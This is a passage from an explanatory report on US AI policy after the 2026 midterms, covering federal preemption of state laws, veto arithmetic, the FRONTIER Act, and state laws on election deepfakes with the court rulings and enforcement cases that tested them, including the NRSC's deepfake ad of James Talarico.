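The polls offer much less guidance on what a crackdown should involve. Cygnal's respondents also wanted one on health insurers and pharmaceutical companies, so their answers may partly reflect anger at large companies in general. At the Newsweek event, Nick Penniman of the political reform group Issue One called for a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, was wary of treating opposition to data centers as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment. He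 also said Democrats and others did not yet have "a robust policy response" to workers' fears of losing their jobs to AI.

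## The Cato Institute's three lessons and other policy forecasts

A new federal AI law needs the support of both a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. For this reason, the law professor Aziz Huq, writing in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), doesn't expect a broad federal law soon, and neither does Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute. Both expect the next round of rules to come from the states, which Thierer regrets and Huq sees as an opportunity. Other writers, including one at the Cato Institute, think divided government could still produce a modest federal law.

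### Cato's three reasons

Huddleston and Gardner consider the midterms significant for AI policy because of the part AI played in the election itself, the AI questions on ballots and AI's role in voters' decisions, and the effect of the results on existing policy debates. These are sensible factors to consider, but how much each matters is debatable.

AI may have played only a small part in the campaign. Alexander (2026) argues in *The United States midterms come for AI* that AI mattered mainly as a subject of debate and did not play a major role through deepfakes or "epic amounts of disturbing content". Alexander, who writes about AI and universities, published this five days after the vote and admitted to having learned little so far. The argument does fit the low share of ad spending that went to AI-generated ads.

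Cato's point about the campaign could be right even if Wright is correct that the ads didn't work, because the ads could affect policy without changing any votes. Members of Congress who have seen AI-made doubles of themselves on television have a personal reason to care about the subject, and some of November's winners were complaining about deepfakes on election night.

Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere the question was on the ballot, yet AI came last in the Cygnal poll on what drove people's votes. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser at Newsweek's post-election event, offered a possible explanation. According to Mills, Mamo said voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control. That kind of unease gives legislators a reason to act on AI but no specific policy to pursue.

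Polls may also miss some of AI's influence. Early in 2026, Leicht argued in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) that worries about AI show up in surveys as worries about other issues, such as jobs, inequality or the environment. If so, Cygnal's 1 percent understates concern about AI. But on this view almost any economic complaint could count as a complaint about AI. A pollster could test the idea by asking people who named jobs or prices whether they blamed AI.

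Supporters of regulation also point to candidates who won. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, report that candidates backed by Tomorrow Together, a political committee that supports advocates of AI and data center regulation, won all six races in which it spent money. The newsletter's headline says the midterms favored such candidates, but Hiscott and Hendrycks acknowledge in the text that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. This seems right, because a committee can choose candidates who are already ahead. If each of the six had a 90 percent chance of winning, all six would win about 53 percent of the time.

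Cato's point about existing policy debates is the easiest to defend, because a change of majority changes who chairs committees and which bills come to a vote. Still, Trump remains in office, and the main federal proposals on AI predate the election. The biggest of these policy debates is about preemption.

### What preemption would do

Preemption is when federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The Constitution provides the basis for it in a clause that makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts, and judges can also find that a state law is preempted because it conflicts with a federal one.

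A preemption clause can make a federal rule a ceiling, the most that any state can demand, or a floor, the least that developers must do. Suppose a federal law required AI developers to hire an outside auditor every two years, and a state wanted an audit every year. The state's requirement would be void if the federal rule were a ceiling, but could stand if it were a floor.

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to hold back state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) describes three attempts:

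- **December 11, 2025:** Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a legal team with no other job than challenging the states' AI laws. The order also cut off part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband program, from states whose AI laws count as "onerous".
- **March 20, 2026:** the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
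- **July 1, 2026:** the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement. Under the statement, federal rules would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. The president can use an executive order to tell federal lawyers to sue and to try to withhold money, but a state law stays in force until a court blocks it or the legislature changes it.

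Legislatures sometimes change their laws under pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the rewrite, but the case shows that a legal threat can weaken a state law without preemption.

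Other states seem to have taken less notice of Trump's warning not to regulate AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after the warning, that states were increasingly regulating AI.

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the administration's efforts. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, and its five original cosponsors included the Republican Scott Franklin of Florida and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. The requirements would depend on the developer's size.

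In exchange, the bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast notes that it would leave alone state laws that apply to everyone, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for children, and the terms on which states buy AI. Much of what states have been legislating about would fall outside those three areas, unless courts read "developer" very broadly.

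### The veto arithmetic

Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own, but they need four Republican senators to end debate on it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 28 to 30 Republican representatives if every member voted and no Democrat defected. The Senate would be harder, because they would need a quarter of its 44 Republicans, compared with about one in six in the House. Absences would help a little, but if no Republican senator supported the override, 16 would have to be absent for the 56 Democrats to make up two-thirds of those voting.

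A bill with 60 to 66 supporters in the Senate can therefore reach Trump's desk but lacks the votes to override his veto. It can still become law without his endorsement if he neither signs nor returns it within ten days, not counting Sundays, and Congress is in session.

The same numbers limit the administration, because a law overriding state AI rules must pass a House in which Democrats hold about 60 percent of the seats and their leaders decide what comes to a vote. Democrats can therefore block such a law, and Trump can block any law they propose to regulate AI companies.

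### Could the veto produce a light-touch law?

In Cato's November 13 follow-up, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) sees this standoff as an opportunity. Members of the new Congress have shown an appetite for what Londoño calls heavy-handed regulation, but the administration prefers a light touch and could veto any bill. Londoño concludes that Congress could pass limited rules that address the main concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation.

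Trump's veto makes a strict federal law unlikely, but that alone doesn't make a light one likely. Congress can also pass nothing, and the states will then carry on legislating. Suppose a Democratic senator rates a strict federal law 9 out of 10, no federal law 5, and a light law that overrides the states 3. The veto takes away the first option, but the senator would still prefer no law to the light one.

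To win that senator's vote, supporters of a light-touch law would have to add stricter rules or leave more power with the states. The administration also has more to lose from a deadlock than many Democrats do, since it has spent a year trying to stop state AI laws. This weakens the bargaining position that Londoño's argument relies on. The opening exists only if libertarians would accept a federal law that leaves many state laws in place.

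On the other side, some Democrats may score a deadlock lower than 5. Politicians who campaigned on AI will want to show results, and a state law passed in California or New York does little for a senator from Ohio. Leicht made a similar argument before the election, saying that too many lawmakers in the old Congress were content to wait, partly because Democrats could expect better terms later. Leicht predicted that far fewer would be satisfied with doing nothing after the midterms, and that a substantial federal law might briefly become possible once the new Congress met.

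Leicht also thought Trump would probably sign a bill that passed Congress, because vetoing a rare agreement on AI would be a liability for Vice President JD Vance, a likely presidential candidate. In Leicht's view, the opportunity to pass a law would end as the presidential primaries approached, from about late 2027, when candidates would gain more from arguing about AI than from settling the issue.

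Leicht expected narrow majorities, in which a few defectors could sink any deal, but House Democrats can now lose at least 42 of their own members and still pass a bill. However, such a large majority may also lead them to write a more partisan bill, and Republican primary voters might reward Vance for vetoing it. Leicht's reasoning about the signature works best for a bill that many Republicans have voted for.

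A law passed in such a window might not be a good one. Leicht worried about a trade in which one side gets broad preemption with few substantive rules, and the other gets narrow provisions about whatever harms are in the news.

Some of those pressing for a federal law aren't asking for light regulation. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, published on December 2, argue that Congress, not the states, must take decisive action because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Thierer's forecast links to an R Street commentary whose title also says that Congress should lead on AI policy instead of the states. People who want federal control may want strict rules or hardly any, so their agreement on who should regulate AI does little to settle what a law should contain.

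Some in the technology industry also want federal rules. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported two days after the vote that the industry coalition Chamber of Progress wanted the new Congress to set AI safety standards. The coalition also hoped for more attention to consumer protection and to people's access to the benefits of technology. This is mildly encouraging for Londoño, because a deal is easier to reach when some of the affected businesses are asking for one.

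### More state laws, welcome or not

Writing for the R Street Institute on November 4, Thierer predicted that a Democratic Congress would put more effort into investigations and subpoenas than into working with the White House. States would then keep adding to a "growing patchwork of AI laws". Chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, in which software sets what customers pay, would again be major subjects. Thierer also expects a new class of rules for robots, and expects data center moratoriums to become more onerous as governments add permit conditions.

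The part about investigations is plausible, since Democrats can arrange hearings and subpoenas much more easily than they can pass a new law. In *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Franzen (2026) also counts spending negotiations among the Democrats' new powers, and advises businesses to be ready to explain how their AI systems work, who benefits and what happens when they fail. A company could face those questions at a hearing even if Congress never passes an AI law.

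Thierer's forecast leaves out Congress's power over spending. Congress has to pass bills to fund the government, and Democrats could attach an AI provision to one of them, so that Trump could reject it only by vetoing the whole bill. This may not be a promising approach. Leicht points out that Republicans failed in the fall of 2025 to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which usually passes, and thinks a single influential legislator can easily block such an attempt.

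Thierer's prediction about legislation is also hard to prove wrong, because it only rules out "comprehensive" federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act would impose three kinds of duty on a small number of developers. If Trump signed it next year, Thierer could still say that no comprehensive law had passed. The patchwork of state laws would survive too, since the bill would still let states legislate on most of the subjects that Thierer expects them to take up.

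Thierer's colleague Nicholas Thielman predicts more support in Congress for "AI New Deal" bills, which would pay for job training and better unemployment benefits. He objects to the spending because, he says, there is no clear evidence so far that AI has affected labor markets. Another colleague, Josh Withrow, expects congressional hearings in preparation for antitrust cases against large technology companies.

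Huq's essay also presents federal action as blocked "for now", but it treats state and local measures as steps toward national regulation. The argument starts from AI companies' heavy borrowing to build data centers, which means they have to sell AI on a huge scale to recover the investment. Huq doubts that AI will make the economy much more productive, and thinks businesses are more likely to buy it as a cheap replacement for office workers.

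If that works, income moves from workers to the owners of capital. Most democracies tax capital more lightly than wages, so governments would collect less money just as more people needed help. If it fails, Huq expects the companies to demand a rescue like the one banks received in 2008 and 2009, because pensions and retirement accounts depend heavily on their shares.

The scale of the investment makes the worry reasonable. Huq cites an estimate that US spending on AI will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. The essay puts the companies' debt in August at more than $500 million. That must be a mistake for $500 billion, because the Forbes article it links to describes a half-trillion-dollar gamble.

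Huq's two cases leave out some milder ones. AI could raise the output of office workers without replacing most of them, or AI companies could disappoint their investors without needing a rescue. Thielman's point about the labor market doesn't refute Huq, because it concerns what AI has done to jobs so far, while Huq is describing what would have to happen for the companies to earn their money back.

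Huq concedes that voters probably perceive this dilemma "only weakly", and gives the left the job of explaining it to them. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on a mandate for AI regulation, but it does require moving beyond local votes, because a developer that loses a rezoning fight in one township can look for land in the next, and a township has no say over wages or bank rescues. Jacobin advises the states to make technology companies bear the social costs of their data centers.

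Thierer and Huq disagree most about those costs. Thierer warns that many different state mandates will be confusing and expensive for AI businesses, especially small companies that build applications, and will put the future of open-source AI in doubt. Huq sees making AI companies pay more as much of the purpose of regulation. Thierer would consider a rule that charged data center owners for new power lines a burden on innovators, while Huq would consider the charge fair.

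Thierer's complaint may even explain how Huq's plan could work. Companies that face many different state rules have a reason to ask Congress for a single national one, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors already cite avoiding a patchwork as a reason for their bill. More state laws could therefore make a federal law more likely. The danger for Huq is that Congress might pass a weak law that overrides the stricter state rules that prompted it.

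### The first month after the vote

Most of these forecasts can't be tested before the new Congress meets in January. The old Congress had made little progress by the fall. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Two days earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. Any bill that doesn't become law before the old Congress ends in early January expires, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

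In June, Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, proposed a draft with Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill barred new state obligations in its three areas. The most informative move since the Democrats' election victory came on November 19, when Trahan published a section-by-section outline calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand.

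This fits Leicht's account of the old Congress, in which Democrats would get better terms by waiting. It fits Londoño's less well, because the veto threat was as real on November 19 as in July, and the leading Democrat on the bill still asked for more. But this was an opening demand, and Trahan may be willing to trade some of it away.

A floor also creates a problem for the bill's Republican supporters. Obernolte and Franklin presented the FRONTIER Act as a source of uniform national standards, but a floor would let California or New York set stricter ones. If the bill loses its Republican votes as a result, it could pass the House and then fail in the Senate, four votes short.

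It would also be hard to say which state laws are more protective than a federal one. If a federal law gave 50 developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and a state law gave only the five largest developers three days, the state law would be stricter about time but looser about coverage. Who would decide whether such a state law stands is one of the open questions Broadband Breakfast lists for the next Congress.

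Broadband Breakfast asked on November 29 whether the administration's efforts in court, through the Justice Department's task force or the trade commission's theory, would produce a ruling before Congress wrote a statute. A ruling for the administration would strengthen its bargaining position with Democrats, who would find leaving matters to the states less attractive. A ruling for the states would have the opposite effect.

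State governments have had little time to act on the results because most of the winners haven't taken office. PBS News expects tougher regulation of data centers after Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where many data centers are being built and Republicans had long held the office. Ruddock notes that the election also changed the membership of state legislatures and regulatory agencies, which will matter because a governor can't end a tax break or rewrite electricity rates alone. The Texas legislative session that begins in January will be an early test of Thierer's prediction about data centers.

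*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the vote. The sell-off suggests that investors thought the election was bad for technology companies, but it doesn't show whether they feared a federal law, a shortage of data centers or a year of subpoenas. Smith forecasts that the patchwork will continue, but that a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

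## Proposed rules for AI in campaign ads

Congress has not passed a law on AI in campaign ads, so most of the rules that applied in 2026 came from the states. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported in August that House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes if they won the chamber. They won it, but the bill would still need Republican support. Judges have blocked several state laws, and critics of the rest argue that legislators should punish particular lies instead of regulating AI.

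### Three kinds of rule

A ban makes it illegal to spread a deceptive deepfake, usually only in a set period before an election. A disclaimer rule allows an ad containing a deepfake as long as the ad discloses the use of AI. A law against specific deceptions prohibits certain lies, such as a false election date, whether they are told by a cloned voice or a hired actor.

The table compares three state laws, which differ in their details. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes Minnesota's deepfake ban, and *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (MediaPost, 2026) describes Montana's disclaimer law. Judge Stras quotes the third, a separate Minnesota law on lies about voting, in his ruling in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026).

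| | Minnesota's deepfake ban | Montana's disclaimer law | Minnesota's law on voting lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is liable | Anyone who spreads the deepfake or contracts to have it spread | Campaigns and committees that run the ad | Anyone who causes the false information to reach people |
| When it applies | 90 days before an election or party convention, and once absentee voting starts | 60 days before an election | 60 days before an election |
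| What the other side must prove | The fake would convince a reasonable person; the person shown didn't consent; the distributor knew or should have known it was fake, and meant to hurt a candidate or influence the result | The ad shows a candidate or party using AI; the sponsor meant to damage their reputation or deceive a voter; the disclaimer is missing | The speaker knew the information was materially false and meant to hinder or prevent someone from voting |
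| Consequences | Criminal penalties; a guilty state or local candidate also loses the nomination or office | Civil and criminal penalties | Criminal charges, damages, a civil penalty of up to $1,000, and court orders to stop |

A ban like Minnesota's doesn't cover obvious fakes, such as "Bonkers Bichler", or anything that appears before the ban period starts. The "should have known" standard makes the law easier to enforce, but it can also apply to someone who carelessly shares a fake clip believing it is real.

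Campaigns with lawyers will usually comply with disclaimer rules, but anonymous hoaxers won't. Many of these laws also apply only to campaigns, not to social media users, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (March 2026).

A law that bans only lies about how to vote doesn't cover most attack ads, because their false claims are about an opponent. Legislators can extend the law to other deceptions, such as impersonating a candidate, but each addition brings it closer to general regulation of political speech.

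Some states have instead given people rights over their own face and voice. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a candidate in Montana or Virginia can sue over an AI imitation much as a company can sue over a copied trademark. Some states with such laws exempt political campaigns.

### How the 31 states divide

According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, which Axios cited in August, 31 states had passed election deepfake laws. The laws were in effect in 29 of them, and courts had permanently blocked those of the other two, California and Hawaii. Of the 29 states, 26 required disclosure and three had bans. Maryland's ban applies all year, while Minnesota's and Texas's apply for a limited time before an election.

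MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also has a total of 31 but lists Oregon as a fourth state with a ban. This is probably a mistake, since Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) describes the state's law as requiring candidates to disclose their use of AI. Greenwood's count of 30 states with some sort of disclaimer requirement is higher than 26, perhaps because it includes some of the bans or blocked laws.

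The disclosure laws differ widely in their details. Most apply only in the 90 days before an election. Some specify the disclaimer's exact words and font size, while others require only a simple statement. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the deepfake and when. Most laws exempt satire and news reporting in some form.

In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake ad can sue to have it taken down, according to Wiley. California's law let almost anyone sue, but in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

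These counts leave out general laws against voter fraud or impersonation, which may cover some of the same conduct. Powers Gardner and Cleland say coverage is uneven across states, with some relying on fraud laws that weren't written for elections.

### Enforcement during the campaign

The best-documented case is from Montana, where the political committee Accountability in State Government sent out mailers attacking legislators' voting records. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, runs the committee's advertising. The mailers' AI-generated pictures showed politicians with oversized pronoun buttons and money flowing from a gasoline pump, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from Bartel's lawyers.

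Opponents filed three complaints with the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, and Bartel sued in May to overturn the law. The complaints stayed open for months. On August 20, the day before a court hearing, the commissioner concluded that the mailers were satire, which the law exempts, and promised to dismiss all three.

Judge Susan Watters blocked enforcement anyway on September 16. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that Watters found Bartel and the committee had good reason to fear enforcement after what happened during the primary. The order protects only them, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else for the last seven weeks of the campaign.

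The slow process would have been just as bad if the mailers had been deceptive, because a regulator who takes months to decide can't stop a false ad before people vote. When the ad is satire, the delay keeps the satirist under investigation.

Bruce Blakeman also cited satire in his defense against the complaint over his unlabelled ads in New York. News coverage of the 2026 campaign apparently includes no report of a fine or conviction under a state deepfake law, though only 27 percent of the AI-generated ads WMP had found by mid-October carried a disclaimer. Many of the unlabelled ads were probably legal, and some complaints may still be open, but sponsors who ignored the rules seem to have run little risk.

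### What the courts have decided

Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict political speech because of its content. The state then has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. Protecting voters from deception may well be a compelling interest, but states have had trouble showing that their laws are narrow enough.

One of California's two laws, AB 2839, prohibited "materially deceptive" digital content about elections from 120 days before a vote until, in some cases, 60 days after it. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, challenged the law, and Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Mendez struck it down in August 2025, writing that California "cannot preemptively sterilize political content", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

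The other law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove deceptive election content. It failed in court because of Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer in March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. The appeal covers at least AB 2655.

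Hawaii's law punished people who recklessly distributed deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. The law allowed such media if they carried a disclaimer, but Judge Shanlyn Park still ruled against it in January 2026, finding that it discriminated by content and by speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) considers the law overly broad. One reason to agree is that almost any effective political ad risks changing how people vote.

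Both states have since tried less direct approaches. California now requires labels on AI-generated images in general, and in July Hawaii banned deepfakes of people in ads without their consent.

The Montana ruling suggests that disclaimer laws in other states may also be vulnerable, because Watters found that Montana's law probably violates the First Amendment even though it only required a label. The problem seems to have been that an AI-generated ad needed the label if it damaged a candidate's reputation, but one that flattered a candidate didn't, unless it was meant to deceive. Manney (2026) makes this objection in the subtitle of *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a commentary on a conservative site, writing that Montana "wrote criticism into the offense". A law that required the same label on flattering and hostile ads would avoid this problem.

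It could still face the objection that a compulsory label ruins the joke. The satire site The Babylon Bee made that argument when it sued over New Mexico's law in August. The law exempts satire from one of its offenses only if the satire carries an AI disclaimer, according to The Washington Times (2026). Fines can reach $20,000, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo*, a page by the Bee's lawyers.

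Minnesota's ban has survived so far, for procedural reasons. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged it over an AI video in which Kamala Harris appeared to say things she never said. Kohls had labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was parody, and Franson shared Musk's post.

On February 9, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled that Kohls couldn't sue, because a video labelled as parody isn't a deepfake under the law. Franson could sue because her post had no label, but she couldn't get an emergency order because she had waited 16 months. The court did not decide the First Amendment question. The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing in March, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

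Musk's company X brought a separate case. The judge put X's constitutional claims on hold during Kohls's appeal (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025) and later ruled that X had no standing to raise Section 230. It is still unclear whether the Minnesota ban is constitutional, so its survival shouldn't encourage other states much.

### Punishing the lie instead of the tool

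In their election-day article, Powers Gardner and Cleland argue that AI is too hard to define in a statute. Deceivers can evade a narrow definition by switching to a different tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. They also point out that the Supreme Court, in *United States v. Alvarez*, held that the First Amendment generally protects even lies.

Their answer is to leave AI out of it and prohibit specific harmful acts:

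- lying about when, where or how to vote
- impersonating candidates or election officials
- inventing endorsements
- hiding who paid for a message

The proposed rules would require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive voters or keep them from voting. They would apply only shortly before voting and focus mainly on campaigns and paid consultants. A label would be preferred to a ban where a label is enough, provided the same rule applies to human-made and AI-made ads.

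The point about definitions is weaker than it looks, because Minnesota's ban depends on whether a reasonable person would believe the fake, so a deceiver gains nothing by switching software. Powers Gardner and Cleland also concede that AB 2839, their main example of a failed law, was closer to a ban on deception than a ban on technology. It failed because it was too broad, which is a good reason to write narrow laws but little evidence on whether a law should mention AI.

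Their proposal would also miss some of the fakes that worry them. They open with fabricated evidence of election fraud and cite the Los Angeles County registrar, who said people used AI to manipulate footage of ballot counting during the June primary. Such fakes can come from ordinary social media users and can appear after the polls close, but the proposed rules focus on campaigns in the days before voting.

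The proposal's biggest legal problem is an Eighth Circuit ruling from August 20, about ten weeks before the article, on Minnesota's law on lies about voting. That law has much of what Powers Gardner and Cleland ask for. It doesn't mention AI, it requires a knowing falsehood and an intent to interfere with voting, and it applies for only 60 days. The court nevertheless ruled that the state probably can't enforce it against the Minnesota Voters Alliance, a group that says people on supervised release after a felony conviction may not vote, although state law allows them to.

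Stras gave several reasons for the decision. False statements about voting aren't one of the traditional exceptions to the First Amendment. Fraud is an exception, but a fraud case requires that somebody acted on the lie, and Minnesota's law didn't require that. The state could also have told everyone on supervised release what their rights were. And the law was one-sided, since it punished people for saying that felons can't vote but not for saying that 16-year-olds can.

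The order protects only the Alliance and its members, and some laws of this kind could still survive. The Alliance was making an argument about the state constitution, whereas a call that gives the wrong election date only misstates a fact. Election officials would also find it much harder to correct a false date overnight, because they wouldn't know who had received the call.

But the reasoning applies well beyond felons, because the court applies strict scrutiny to any law against false political speech, a category that would include many fake endorsements. Stras also objected to the part of the law that lets courts stop speech in advance. Without that power, a state can punish a lie told the night before an election but can't stop it in time.

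### The Biden robocall

Powers Gardner and Cleland cite the 2024 robocall in New Hampshire as a case that authorities could pursue without a law written for AI. Prosecutors charged the consultant behind it, Steve Kramer, under existing state laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million under its rules against faking caller ID.

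In the state case, however, a jury acquitted Kramer on every charge in June 2025. The defense argued that the laws didn't fit the facts, because the national party hadn't sanctioned the primary and Biden wasn't a declared candidate on the ballot. The Washington Examiner's *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That's the point* opens almost the same way as Powers Gardner and Cleland's piece, but its headline is more confident, despite the acquittal.

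The fine is better evidence for rules that apply whatever tool is used, though not for rules about lying to voters. The FCC punished Kramer for disguising where the calls came from, and could have done so even if the message had been true. The agency also made a rule specifically about AI in February 2024, when it declared that AI voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on robocalls, according to *Deepfake Crackdowns*.

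A ban like Minnesota's might have suited the Kramer case better than the laws New Hampshire used, because it covers sound recordings and applies even if the person whose voice is faked isn't a candidate. Kramer's lawyers could still have argued that an unsanctioned primary wasn't a real election. New Hampshire could extend its law beyond candidates without mentioning AI, by prohibiting the impersonation of any real person to influence a vote.

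Powers Gardner and Cleland praise the Texas ban as narrow. By their description it covers only video, so it wouldn't have applied to the Biden call, which was audio.

Other prosecutions under older laws have had mixed results. Federal prosecutors have used a Reconstruction-era conspiracy law against people who deceive voters, but in 2025 an appeals court overturned a prominent conviction because the government hadn't proved a conspiracy.

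### The case for bans and disclaimers

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, campaigns for state deepfake laws. Its *Tracker* bases the case for them on the risk that somebody could release a fake hours before an election, when nobody has time to debunk it. This answers judges who say that the remedy for false speech is true speech. It best supports bans that apply only shortly before an election, like Texas's, since a candidate has plenty of time to answer a fake released months earlier.

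Public Citizen also says these laws have had bipartisan support in every state that passed one. In a statement before the midterms, the group urged Congress not to override them.

The Brennan Center takes the threat seriously but has long had doubts about how states draft their laws. NBC News' *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes* reported in 2024 on an analysis by Lawrence Norden, the center's vice president. Norden found that most of the laws were so broad that they would face difficult court challenges, while a few were so narrow that they left deceivers plenty of options. Hawaii's law later failed in court, partly because it was too broad.

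Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading people. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, offered a possible reason in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026): seeing a politician do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even if they know the scene is fake.

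This is consistent with the 2025 experiment in which AI labels hardly changed how persuasive policy messages were, although that experiment tested honest written arguments rather than fake videos.

Labels could still be worth having, because a voter who reads "AI-generated" knows the footage isn't real, even if they think less of the candidate anyway. A clear label may be enough if legislators want voters to know what they are watching. But it probably won't stop fakes from hurting candidates, and legislators with that goal would need a ban that can survive in court.

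### The Talarico ad under each rule

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released its deepfake of James Talarico in March 2026. Talarico appears to stand in front of a Texas flag and read social media posts he wrote years earlier, including one that calls radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. The fake Talarico also adds, "So true. So true." The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in the bottom right corner, where, as The American Prospect noted, many voters might miss them. An NRSC spokesperson defended the ad, saying Democrats were panicking at "James Talarico's own words".

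Texas's ban didn't apply when the ad came out, because it covers only the last 30 days before an election and the November vote was more than seven months away. If the NRSC had released the ad in late October, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the committee intended to deceive. The NRSC could have pointed to the label and the real posts. The prosecutor could have answered that the label was hard to see, that Talarico never made the video and that the added comments were invented. The comments would have been the strongest part of the prosecutor's case, because they show Talarico endorsing the posts today in words he didn't write.

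Minnesota's 90-day ban wouldn't have covered a March ad either. If the ad had run in October, whether the ban applied would probably have depended on the ad's label. The Eighth Circuit accepted Kohls's label as proof that his video wasn't a deepfake, but that label identified the video as a parody. A few faint words in a corner may not stop a reasonable person from believing the footage.

The NRSC's label already met part of what a disclaimer rule would require. It might have been too small in a state that sets a minimum font size, in which case the NRSC would have had to enlarge it. But even with a large "AI-generated" label, viewers wouldn't know which parts of the ad were true. They might believe the added comments, or decide that the posts were fake too. A more useful label would state that Talarico wrote the posts but never read them on camera or made the comments.

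The ad isn't about how to vote, so a law against lies about voting wouldn't cover it. Powers Gardner and Cleland's rule against impersonating candidates comes closer to covering it. They think anything legal without AI should stay legal with it. An actor could legally read Talarico's posts aloud in an ad, but viewers would know the actor wasn't Talarico, so a fairer comparison is a lookalike whom the NRSC passed off as Talarico. That could count as impersonation if the NRSC meant to deceive viewers, but Powers Gardner and Cleland's rules would apply only just before voting, so they wouldn't have covered the ad in March.

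In September, Ken Paxton's campaign released another realistic deepfake of Talarico. It was based on real remarks but changed some of the wording, according to Walker. A 90-day ban would have covered the ad from its release, but Texas's 30-day ban could apply only if the ad was still running after early October.

A law that gives people rights over their own likeness fits both ads best, because Talarico would mainly have to show that he hadn't consented. He wouldn't need to prove that anyone was deceived, and the date wouldn't matter. But unless such a law exempted parody, it would let politicians block AI-generated jokes about themselves, and it would probably face the same First Amendment objections as California's.

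## Campaign norms and expectations for 2028

State laws posed little risk to sponsors of AI-generated ads in 2026, so any restraint depended mostly on norms. Norms are shared expectations that people enforce through reputation, for example by criticizing a campaign or refusing to hire a consultant. Most Democratic campaigns followed a norm against making AI-generated ads. Among Republicans, that norm was already weakening in late 2025, as was the norm against inventing an opponent's words.

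### How the taboo weakened

Campaigns at first held back from using generative AI. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, November 2025), a study cited in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), found that they were wary of it because they expected the press and the public to react badly.

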